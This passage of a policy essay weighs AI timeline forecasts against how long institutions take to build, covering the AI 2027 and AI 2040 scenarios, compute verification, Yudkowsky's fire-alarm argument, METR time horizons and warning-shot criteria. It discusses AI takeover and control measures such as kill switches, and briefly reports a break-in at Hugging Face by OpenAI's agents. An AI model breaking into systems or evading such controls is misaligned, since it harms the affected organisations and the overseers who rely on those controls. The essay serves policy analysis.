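Much of the difference comes from the middle column. An AI could replace every programmer at Anthropic and still be unable to assemble a model car. A definition that covers every occupation is stricter still, because a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay the date when the definition is met.

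Wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts asked its "every task" and "every occupation" questions of separate, randomly chosen groups of researchers. A machine that is better at every task ought to be able to do every job, yet the median for occupations was 69 years later, so neither date looks like a settled belief. The survey also predates three years of progress, and medians in this series have moved quickly. A year earlier, they were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

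The forecasts also assume different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That is reasonable for planning, because a government deciding whether to act wants to know what happens if it doesn't. But it gives an earlier date than a forecast that allows for delays. The Forecasting Research Institute's condition also makes its date look earlier. If there is a 20% chance that AGI does not come before 2100, the year by which it is more likely than not to exist must be later than 2050.

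The hardest disagreement is over what today's results mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. But two people can expect the same scores and still have very different timelines if one thinks scores reveal little about the ability to do real jobs. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Better benchmark forecasts would not settle it, though evidence about how AI performs inside actual organisations might.

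### How long institutions take to build

There is less research on how long institutions take to build than on AI timelines, even though records of past institution-building are much easier to find. Three cases give some idea of the range.

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953. Governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency came into being in July 1957, a little over three and a half years after the proposal. It had no working inspection system at first. Its first safeguards rules date from 1961, and the treaty that obliged most countries to accept inspections came into force in 1970. The inspection system, which is what people now want to copy for AI, therefore took longer to build than the organisation itself.

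The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to begin in August 2026, with some following a year later. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. If those dates hold, the Act's central duties will begin between six and a half and seven and a half years after the Commission proposed it.

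The United Kingdom moved much faster, going from announcement to useful work in about thirteen months. The government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) that November, and published the institute's first test results on leading models in May 2024. But ministers could do this with a budget and some hiring, because the institute received no legal power to make companies let it test their models.

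These cases differ mainly in how many people had to agree. One government spending its own money needed about a year. Dozens of states writing a statute needed nearly four, and a law that binds private companies across a continent is taking about seven. Institutions that can compel others to act seem to take longer to build, which is a problem for early preparation because most advocates think the worst cases would require compulsion.

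Three cases are too few to generalize from, and they leave out institutions that were proposed but never built. Including those would make the typical build time longer. But all three began without an emergency, and governments can move faster when they are frightened or when the problem is narrow. The 1987 ozone treaty, for example, took effect within sixteen months of being signed.

An agency that started in October 2026 and took as long as the atomic agency would open around the middle of 2030. That is about the same time as Lifland's median for the automated coder, two years after Kokotajlo's and two years before the later Metaculus date. A law on the AI Act's schedule would start to apply between spring 2033 and early 2034, after all of those dates but well before the Forecasting Research Institute's. A British-style institute could begin publishing in late 2027. Whether Premise 2 is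 true therefore depends on the institution and the forecast.

### AI 2027 and its grades

Dated scenarios place AI progress and institutions' responses on the same timeline. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. China steals one of the models, the United States and China race, and the story splits into two endings, one in which they keep racing and one in which they slow down. Government is slow throughout. The Department of Defense begins working with OpenBrain in late 2026, but its procurement rules delay the work, and within about a year the AI has surpassed anything those rules were written for.

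A scenario like this cannot be evidence for its own dates. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a detailed hypothesis is valuable even if that hypothesis is unlikely. The exercise can show what follows from a date. If the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes less than a year, no agency, law or treaty begun after the automated coder appears will be ready in time.

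The title encouraged a stronger reading. According to the consultant Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028 by the time the team finished, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. At publication, then, every author thought the events set in 2027 would more likely than not happen later.

Specific predictions have the advantage that people can check them. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project thought events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August it had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At a steady 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

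The early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", held up well. So did the prediction that Chinese companies would be about six months behind, since one index puts the gap at around seven months. But the mid-2026 section has China merging its AI projects and directing chips to a single collective, and the graders found no sign of this. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security the story gives OpenBrain. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though they wonder whether the survey they chose was a poor measure of it. They now believe AI was helping programmers less at the start of the story than they thought in 2025.

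This is a good record for a detailed forecast, but its authors graded it themselves. They removed some older predictions from the August assessment, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the April and August percentages do not measure quite the same things. More importantly, the grades cover the part of the scenario that they considered well grounded. They warned that the forecast becomes much less certain from 2027, when AI in the scenario begins to speed up its own development, so it could be right about revenue and coding in 2026 but wrong about an intelligence explosion a year later.

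The original model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland privately preferred 2030 because a model leaves out problems that nobody has thought of. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. The AI Futures Project also concedes two "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete: nobody knows what length would amount to an automated coder, and people disagree about whether growth in that length will accelerate.

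AI has also changed the world outside AI companies far less than someone shown today's test scores ten years ago might well have expected. If this gap between scores and effects persists, automated coding could arrive on Kokotajlo's schedule but still years before AI has much power over armies or governments. Kokotajlo's side can answer that AI companies are already automating AI research, so the gap may be smallest in the one place that matters for an intelligence explosion. That seems fair, but it makes the case for short warning depend on research inside a few companies, which outsiders can hardly observe.

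### Plan A and its calendar

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* followed in July 2026. It describes Plan A, a course of action the authors recommend but do not predict. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors believe most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed, so they wrote one for Plan A, a method they call scenario scrutiny.

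The story requires a long list of institutions. Hamamoto's account gives the years in which they appear.

| Year in the story | What has to exist |
|---|---|
| 2027 | An American transparency law, which changes little |
| 2029 | A US–China agreement, public declarations of computing power, inspectors in each other's data centres, and devices that can show no AI is in training there |
| 2030 | A multilateral body, the Consortium, with rules that open almost all AI research to view |
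| 2033 | Fees on computing power and robots that pay for a dividend to every American adult |
| 2034 | Data centres placed so that a country loses them if it breaks the agreement |
| 2035 | The authority to hold AI at the level of top human experts |

The schedule is tightest in 2029. First, companies that have bought more than 10,000 advanced AI chips or the equivalent (about $100 million worth) declare them. By the end of the year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Until then, all training of new models stops, though people can keep using existing ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency took three and a half years to set up after Eisenhower proposed it in a 1953 speech, and its founders weren't working against a race that could be over within a year.

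The equipment needed to monitor data centres would also take time to prepare. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this would take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and concludes that verifying compliance with rules on data centres appears possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". If work on the equipment began only when the presidents shook hands in 2029, it would probably not be finished by 2030, when superintelligence would otherwise arrive.

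Plan A addresses this in two ways. The first is to develop the equipment now. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo urged people who understand hardware to start on verification devices and auditing tools. According to the published summary, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, which is small compared with what companies spend on data centres. The second is to use deliberately crude measures in the first year. Lists of chips, visiting inspectors and a halt to training need less preparation than a permanent regulator, so their B is shorter. If the halt holds, it delays the arrival date and increases T, which gives larger institutions with a longer B, such as the Consortium, years to develop.

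Kokotajlo has another reason for wanting to increase T. He thinks that learning how to give a superintelligence acceptable values will take more than a year, and that even a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone. It might take a few years with help from a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed. If he is right, this part of the preparation would take longer than any of his timelines allow, and starting today would not be enough without a pause.

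However, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that his median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and the deal in the story comes in 2029. On that forecast, the deal would more likely than not come after the process it is supposed to prevent has begun. The story's later date reflects the view of Thomas Larsen, its lead author. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This should shorten the build time, since only one country has to agree before anything starts. He also expects it to slow China somewhat, because he thinks Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

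Alexander also gives several reasons why an agreement might not last. Arms control treaties lapse, as the START agreements between the United States and Russia eventually did. China might hide a small share of its chips, and he says the team calculated that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Chips and methods also improve, so a university's computers could one day train a system that now requires a vast data centre. Plan A's institutions therefore have a limited period between the earliest date they can be ready and the date by which they must have done their job.

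### Objections to Plan A

The most damaging criticism is that governments may be unable to carry out the plan. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman writes that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." He argues that state capacity is specific to each task, and that fear does not make a government more capable in general. China is good at building infrastructure and directing firms but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure. The United States has stronger legal institutions but is much less able to direct companies quickly. Friedman argues that the plan assumes each country has the strengths of both.

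He is saying that B, the time institutions take to build, is longer than the authors think because the staff, procedures and habits do not exist yet. That is a serious objection to a deal that goes from proposal to mutual inspection in a single year, but a weaker objection to preparing now. If American officials cannot audit a data centre in 2029 because nobody has trained them, somebody should begin training them in 2026.

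A reader who commented on the announcement doubted that politicians would accept the plan's view of the world in time, because a typical candidate sees AI and China as separate issues and thinks superintelligence sounds absurd. The reader also thought that a frightened government might take over the AI companies, which the authors had not considered. This would lengthen the response delay, which is short in the story because the authors assume that the American government makes good decisions.

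*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. The plan's authors do not think it is likely to happen. Hamamoto reports that five of them gave it a 3% to 15% chance, and gave a race at nearly full speed a 25% to 50% chance. The interview with Kokotajlo gives 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". Lawfare mentions that he changed his estimate soon after publication, so small differences between these ranges mean little.

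A plan with a 10% chance can still be worth preparing for if it would help enough. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals if the United States attempts Plan A, against 25% in a race. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and he is right to be cautious, because they depend on guesses about technology that does not exist and how governments would handle a choice they have not faced. Still, he thinks the difference is large. A funder would do better to ask which parts of Plan A would be useful even if the deal never happened. Chip records and trained inspectors would be, while a dividend funded by robot fees can wait until there are robots to charge for.

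### Very short timelines

Slow institutions can still be useful when timelines may be very short, because forecasters give a range of dates and the institutions could be ready for the later ones. The objection that they are pointless is correct only if one assumes a single early date. Halstead's forecast is among the shorter ones, but it gives a 40% chance that the automated coder comes after January 2030 and a 20% chance that it comes after January 2035. An agency that opened in mid-2030 would therefore have somewhat less than a 40% chance of being in place before the automated coder arrives, and a law that applied from early 2034 would have a little over a 20% chance. Those odds are quite acceptable for insurance against something this serious.

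Slow measures still have to be weighed against faster ones, which are more likely to be ready in time. In the invented example, a measure that takes one year is always ready in time, one that takes four years is ready 75% of the time, and one that takes ten years is ready 25% of the time. For the same effort, the ten-year measure is the better investment only if it would be more than four times as useful as the one-year measure. A treaty that could stop a dangerous race might be that useful, but a ten-year effort to agree on definitions almost certainly isn't.

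An unfinished institution can still help with a technology its designers did not foresee, as the EU's AI Act shows. The Commission's 2021 proposal included little about general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Because the bill was already going through, legislators could add rules for these models, and the first duties applied in August 2025. If the EU had started from scratch after ChatGPT and taken as long as it did with the rest of the law, those duties would not have begun before 2027.

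Unlike a treaty, which binds nobody while it is still being negotiated, a programme of verification research may produce a working device before it is finished. People with very short timelines should therefore prefer work that is useful at each stage, and Kokotajlo's list of next steps roughly fits this description. He wants better tracking of chips, protection for whistleblowers, more AI expertise in government, and limits on how much computing power a company may use for research compared with serving customers. Some of these need legislation and could take years, but none requires an agreement with China.

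The objection is strongest against people who believe in very short timelines but put most of their effort into institutions that are slow to build. Funding can sometimes cover both quick and slow projects, but few officials understand AI, and a legislature will spend only a few weeks on it. Someone who expects automated AI research by the end of 2028 should want those officials to work first on whatever could be in place by 2027, even if a treaty would be the better institution to have in 2035.

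## Whether the signs would be recognised in time

A government that waits for a sign needs people to recognise it and agree that it warrants action. The response delay grows until they do. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms is the best-known argument that they will not agree in time. Researchers who put off safety work were counting on some later event as the signal to begin, and he argued that no such event would come before AGI itself.

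### The smoke-filled room

He begins with a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came in through a vent. Some were alone, some were in groups of three, and others sat with two people secretly working for the experimenters, who glanced up at the smoke and went back to their forms. A psychology textbook from Macmillan gives the results.

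| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | Less than 40% |
| One student with two passive confederates | 10% |

In the groups of three, a report from any one member was enough, but only three of the eight groups reported the smoke, even though it grew thick enough to make people cough. If each student had ignored the others and kept the 75% chance of reporting that they had alone, someone would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups.

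Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees only calm faces, and takes them as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm ends this because everyone hears it and knows that the others have too.

He thinks people also misunderstand their own hesitation. They worry about how they will look if they get up, but believe they are unsure whether there is a fire. He offers a test for AI. Suppose somebody says that a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years is too uncertain to act on. They should imagine that everyone else accepted the same 50% and thought it proper to act. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back.

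The experiment supports this less well than it seems to. Students who had stayed put said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Fear of embarrassment may have encouraged these theories, but the students did not say they had been frightened and pretending to be calm. In another study by the same researchers, participants heard what they took to be someone having a seizure in another room. When they believed that four other people were listening, only 31% tried to help before it ended. The other listeners could not see them, so the participants had little reason to fear looking foolish. They may have assumed that somebody else would deal with it.

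Governments also differ from three students in a waiting room because they can pay people to watch for danger, take months to think, and ask other governments what they make of the evidence. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how likely a government is to miss a sign. It does show that people who would probably have acted if they were alone may do nothing in company, because they treat each other's calm as information. Ministers could make the same mistake if they take comfort from other countries' inaction, and a company with an AI product to sell has good reason to appear unconcerned, as the confederates did. The seizure study suggests that making one named official responsible for responding would be a partial remedy.

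### Why experts may not see it coming

Yudkowsky next argues that even the people closest to a breakthrough often think it is far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People further from the work knew even less. Four years after the Wrights' flight, some respected intellectuals were still saying that heavier-than-air flight was impossible.

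Yudkowsky explains this by saying that an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges how far off it is by what they know themselves. Experts also judge it by how hard their present work is. He asked on Twitter how long it takes for something that stretched the whole field of neural networks to become a week's work for one graduate student, and the most common answer was five years. But researchers at the frontier always find their work difficult, because they have moved on to harder problems, so the difficulty is little evidence of how close AGI is.

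The historical examples are less decisive than they sound. Wright made his remark after a disappointing season of glider trials, and he may have been expressing discouragement more than making a forecast. Fermi's 90% left a 10% chance of a chain reaction, which would have been ample reason to prepare for one. Leo Szilard had already been worrying about it for years. Yudkowsky also picked cases in which the experts were too pessimistic. He grants that people who said "decades away" were often right, but objects that they felt equally sure when they were wrong.

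One commenter on the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is another twenty rolls, so the wait never seems to get shorter even though nobody is making a mistake. The chance of rolling a 1 within the next five rolls is always about 23%, so someone who needs five rolls' notice shouldn't wait for the odds to change. The comparison holds only if past progress doesn't help predict how much is left, which can be checked against measurements of AI.

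Yudkowsky also suspected that confident sceptics had no model of progress. At a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and within months a system had reached about 70%. The Winograd forecast still seems to have held, since a comment beneath *Response to Oren Etzioni*, an online reply to a sceptic's article, puts OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at 71%.

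The essay is most persuasive on how hard the signs are to interpret. When a machine first does something impressive, one likely explanation is that people had overestimated how hard the task was. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mostly that chess could be played without the near-general intelligence it had once seemed to require. Yudkowsky thought the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go was a better sign of progress, because its methods were more general, but he accepted that others could argue the opposite. If we could watch a thousand Earths develop AI, we could count the years between a computer Go champion and AGI, but we have only one, so every sign is open to dispute.

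He imagined sceptics objecting, with AGI almost complete, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems can now do both, at least some of the time. He also expected that saying AGI was ten years away would become respectable only very shortly before it arrived. The heads of leading AI companies now openly say it is less than five years away. Either AGI is close, or he overestimated how long embarrassment would stop people from making such predictions.

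### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. In *Beyond fire alarms* she disputes his account of how alarms work and denies that people need one. She points out that real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm also went off. (The psychologist involved told her that the participants were genuine but that his team never wrote the study up.) In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left quickly once someone in a vest told them to. During a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals, and ten people died in the restaurant.

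Much of this is anecdote, but it makes the common-knowledge explanation look incomplete. Grace thinks alarms mostly help by alerting people who are asleep or in another part of the building. They also carry authority, because a student who ignores one will have to argue with the university, and they are too loud to sit through. They also give a cautious person something to point to besides their own judgement. An AI researcher can point to a survey result in the same way, and the result does not need to convince everyone at once to be useful.

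She argues that societies respond to most dangers without anything like an alarm. For example, one person remarks on a smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. The few who risk embarrassment early make it easier for others to speak. Concern about the ozone layer, early genetic engineering and AI grew roughly this way. In a survey she helped run, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

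Grace is not sure that groups are the ones making a mistake, since the smoke in the experiment was harmless and the students who sat still were right. Fear also doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because she finds it about as hard to wear a cape in public or walk out of a film she is watching with friends. She borrows the word "groupstruck" for anyone hampered by other people watching.

Grace thinks concern builds gradually and people eventually act, rather than waiting until the end as Yudkowsky expects, but her account still allows for a long response delay. Waiting is safe only if the warning is long enough for both that gradual process and the build time. Grace doubts that the process will be quick enough for AI. In a footnote, she says she is more worried than average and suspects that the coordinated moment to act will come too late. But she refutes the argument that someone who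 doubts that AI is dangerous should start acting merely because no clearer sign will ever appear. They should look at the existing signs and allow for the pressure to seem relaxed.

Her best practical point is that people create fire alarms deliberately. They decide how much smoke should set one off, install the siren and hold drills. For AI, she recommends choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, getting respected authorities to agree on what a given score should lead to, and publishing how far away that score is. AI companies' capability thresholds are one attempt at this. Deciding early helps because nobody yet has an awkward result to explain away.

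### Etzioni's canaries

In a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed a set of early warning signs of human-level AI. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Each was a capability that AI did not yet have. Until such capabilities appeared, he thought, worrying about superintelligence was a distraction from problems such as employment and discrimination.

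| Canary | What would count | Where it stands in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing problems | AI decides for itself what it needs to learn and how | Partly met |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving, including in unusual situations | Arguably met in some cities, not generally |
| AI doctors | AI interviews patients, weighs complications and consults colleagues | Met for parts of the job |
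| Limited Turing tests | AI understands everyday questions and holds a substantive conversation | Met |

The conversation canary is the clearest case. Etzioni told Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, that his trophy would not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa could not answer. Ordinary chatbots now handle such questions easily and can discuss a rich topic for hours.

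Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen, and Etzioni's sign was human-level driving. Chatbots can question a patient and suggest a diagnosis, though human doctors still do most of the job. The sign about framing problems is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. Etzioni had in mind the ability to choose what is worth learning, so this sign has only partly appeared.

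When an impressive language model soon appeared, he did not treat it as a sign of AGI. In a conversation that Stanford HAI published that October, he compared GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, to the theorem-proving program that amazed people in the 1950s, and said it was still far short of true intelligence. This was a reasonable view of GPT-3. The web page *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* describes a wider pattern in which AI passed tests that people had proposed as signs, but few concluded that AGI was imminent. Even in 2020, a commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* said that human-level Winograd scores would not impress him much, since the format was narrow and easy to optimise for. The objection was fair, but people can usually find a similar one once a machine is close to passing a test.

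Etzioni also said that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide on red lines that AI must not cross. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that this contradicts the purpose of the canaries, whose collapse is supposed to mean that human-level AI is near. It compares waiting for a collapse before preparing with leaving a public health agency unfunded until a local outbreak starts to spread.

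Etzioni is partly right, because anyone who puts driverless cars or AI doctors into general use will first have to solve smaller versions of the safety problem, and some of those solutions may carry over. But the record on off-switches is not encouraging. ChatGPT, which most people would count as passing his conversation test, came out in November 2022. Members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the summer of 2026, more than three and a half years later. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill, which had not become law when he wrote, would require large AI providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis.

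### METR's time horizon

A warning sign that consists of a single event doesn't show how fast AI is progressing before the event happens. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a measure that comes closer to tracking that pace. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself needs.

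These values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and later updates.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, a small change next to a roughly two-hundredfold increase in three years. Unlike past rolls of the twenty-sided die, this record contains information about what comes next. It also gives a rough idea of how much notice there will be. Going from 12 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes a little under four doublings. At METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2024, which was 89 days, models would reach month-long tasks around January 2027.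 At its estimate for the whole period since 2019, which was about 196 days, they would do so in early 2028. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for cyber tasks, using a stricter measure that requires 80% success.

AI models are now close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that it fails. When a model can do nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of very long ones, and a couple of lucky successes can shift it by hours. Adding more long tasks is slow and expensive because somebody has to write each one and pay skilled people to spend days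 on it.

That is why the latest firm statement is only a lower bound. METR said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, and it does not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. A government that had planned to act when AI reached a horizon of one working week could not now tell from METR's figures whether that had happened.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be hard to interpret. Most employers would not give a week's unsupervised work to a model that fails half the time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to check success, which many jobs don't. The time horizon is good evidence that AI is improving fast at a particular kind of work, but much weaker evidence of how close AI is to running a company or a laboratory.

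### How much notice a hard test gives

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so an AI has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. A government that had chosen 50% as its warning threshold would have seen it crossed within six months of the test's release, and less than six weeks after the best score was still around 30%.

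The rise looks less sudden if one converts the scores into odds. A score of 0.5% is odds of about 1 to 200, 30% is about 3 to 7, and 62.7% is about 5 to 3. The odds roughly tripled every month both before and after July. Three scores from two companies' models are weak evidence of a trend, and the score isn't exactly a chance of success. But the conversion shows why percentages near zero are poor warnings, since an AI may score almost nothing whether it is five months or ten years from passing. By July, a careful observer could have projected the trend from two scores, but only six weeks before September.

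AI models took a little longer to master FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When the test appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in between, after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers. Still, models went from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly all of them in fourteen months. Even the British AI institute, which was set up quickly, needed thirteen months to get from its announcement to its first results.

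A single test can make steady progress look like a jump, because it covers only a narrow range of difficulty. In thirteen months, AI scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose through almost the full range of the test. Over the same period, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the index's trend since 2024.

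Even a dramatic result leaves room for argument, as Yudkowsky said it would. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% in a different set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI said the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like one and says it is not claiming the model is AGI. Anyone seeking reassurance can choose the lower score, or say the games were easier than they looked.

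### Gradual progress and sudden jumps

The number of warning signs depends partly on how AI develops. If a single insight turned weak systems into advanced AI within weeks, there might be almost nothing to see beforehand. Yudkowsky gave a significant probability to a secret project that showed no visible sign until something like Hiroshima. Development so far has been more public. Companies have sold a long series of intermediate systems, outsiders have tested them, and each one has given people a chance to notice where AI is heading. Gradual progress also makes it safer to speak up, because people who sound alarmed may be seen a year later as merely early.

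But more signs do not necessarily mean more time to prepare. Suppose a government wanted its preparations finished by the time AI could do month-long tasks. On METR's figures, the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 would have given it between eleven months and two years' notice. The thirteen months the British institute took would fit only within the longer figure, and the International Atomic Energy Agency and the EU's AI Act each took longer than either.

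Another of Yudkowsky's commenters explained how steady improvement can still lead to an abrupt change. If matching people requires three abilities and AI acquires them one after another, then by the time it reaches the human level in the third, it has spent years improving in the other two and is far beyond people in both. It goes from being a strange tool with an obvious weakness to surpassing people, with hardly any period in which it is merely as good as a person. If the missing ability today is, say, knowing which problems are worth working on, the people who point to that gap may be right and still have little warning before it closes.

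Gradual progress also encourages people to put things off. Each new model is only somewhat better than the last, so this month never seems the obvious time to act. Yudkowsky noticed the same habit among donors to his research institute, where people who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" when that year came. He advised students who meant to donate later in life to give about $5 every three months, so that they would not get used to saying "later".

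He went further and proposed a "law of continued failure", under which an institution incompetent enough to ignore one clear warning will mishandle the next. This is too strong to be a law, as the quick creation of the British institute suggests, but it is a fair warning against assuming that officials who have ignored many signs will respond properly to the next one.

### What has worked as an alarm

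The release of ChatGPT has probably come closest to being a fire alarm for AGI. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* says that some people saw it as one, because it made the public aware of what AI could do and attention to AI safety then increased significantly. It did not show that AGI was near, and experts had known about similar models for some time. It drew attention because hundreds of millions of people could try it and knew that others were trying it too. This fits Grace's suggestion that a change in the social situation does more to raise the alarm than a technical result. She thought Stephen Hawking saying that AI was a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory.

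Benchmarks have had much less effect. The end of FrontierMath Tier 4 was news mainly to people who already followed AI, and no legislature had agreed beforehand to do anything when it happened. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had more effect, since the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited it. But when reporters in Washington asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the break-in had come up there, he answered "not really". Thezvi found it odd that he was asked so few questions about it.

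By September 2026, concern had become respectable among the industry's leaders. Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026) reported that Altman and Musk agreed with him. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Donald Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A minister who says advanced AI may be only a few years away no longer risks looking foolish, as she might have in 2017, but she still can't assume that her colleagues or other governments agree that it is time to act.

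## Whether a harmful incident would prompt action

Few laws have changed because of AI test scores, and many people who worry about AI hope that an accident would lead to more action. They expect AI to cause a limited disaster before it causes a very large one. The limited disaster would frighten the public, and politicians would then pass rules they had refused to pass based on a forecast. People who make this argument often cite Chernobyl, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the saying that regulations are written in blood.

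A theory in political science partly supports this hope. Political scientists call a sudden shock that pushes a neglected problem up the agenda a "focusing event", and some describe policy as staying much the same for years and then changing quickly. Engineers also learn things from accidents that they can't learn from theory. Air-crash investigators work back from each wreck to its causes, and flying has become very safe partly as a result.

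If such an accident is likely, and governments would respond to it well, premise 3 is doubtful, because people could ignore the less obvious warning signs for years and still get a clear one in time. But governments would still need time after the accident to put preparations in place, and the warning would come only after someone had been hurt.

### Eight criteria for a warning that works

Researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed a framework in 2026 for judging whether a warning shot would succeed. It has eight criteria:

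- Likely: the event could plausibly happen.
- Timely: it happens while an effective preventive response is still possible.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
- Sudden: the harm comes quickly enough for society to experience a single moment of alarm.
- Unexpected: people did not already think it would happen, so they have to reconsider their beliefs.
- Attributed to AI: people think AI caused it, whether or not it did.
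- Producing backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development instead of eager for more.
- Response available: somebody has a worked-out, legitimate policy ready, and well-placed people are arguing for it.

The researchers define success as restraints that would meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction. Someone who mainly wanted better computer security would rate the same event as more successful.

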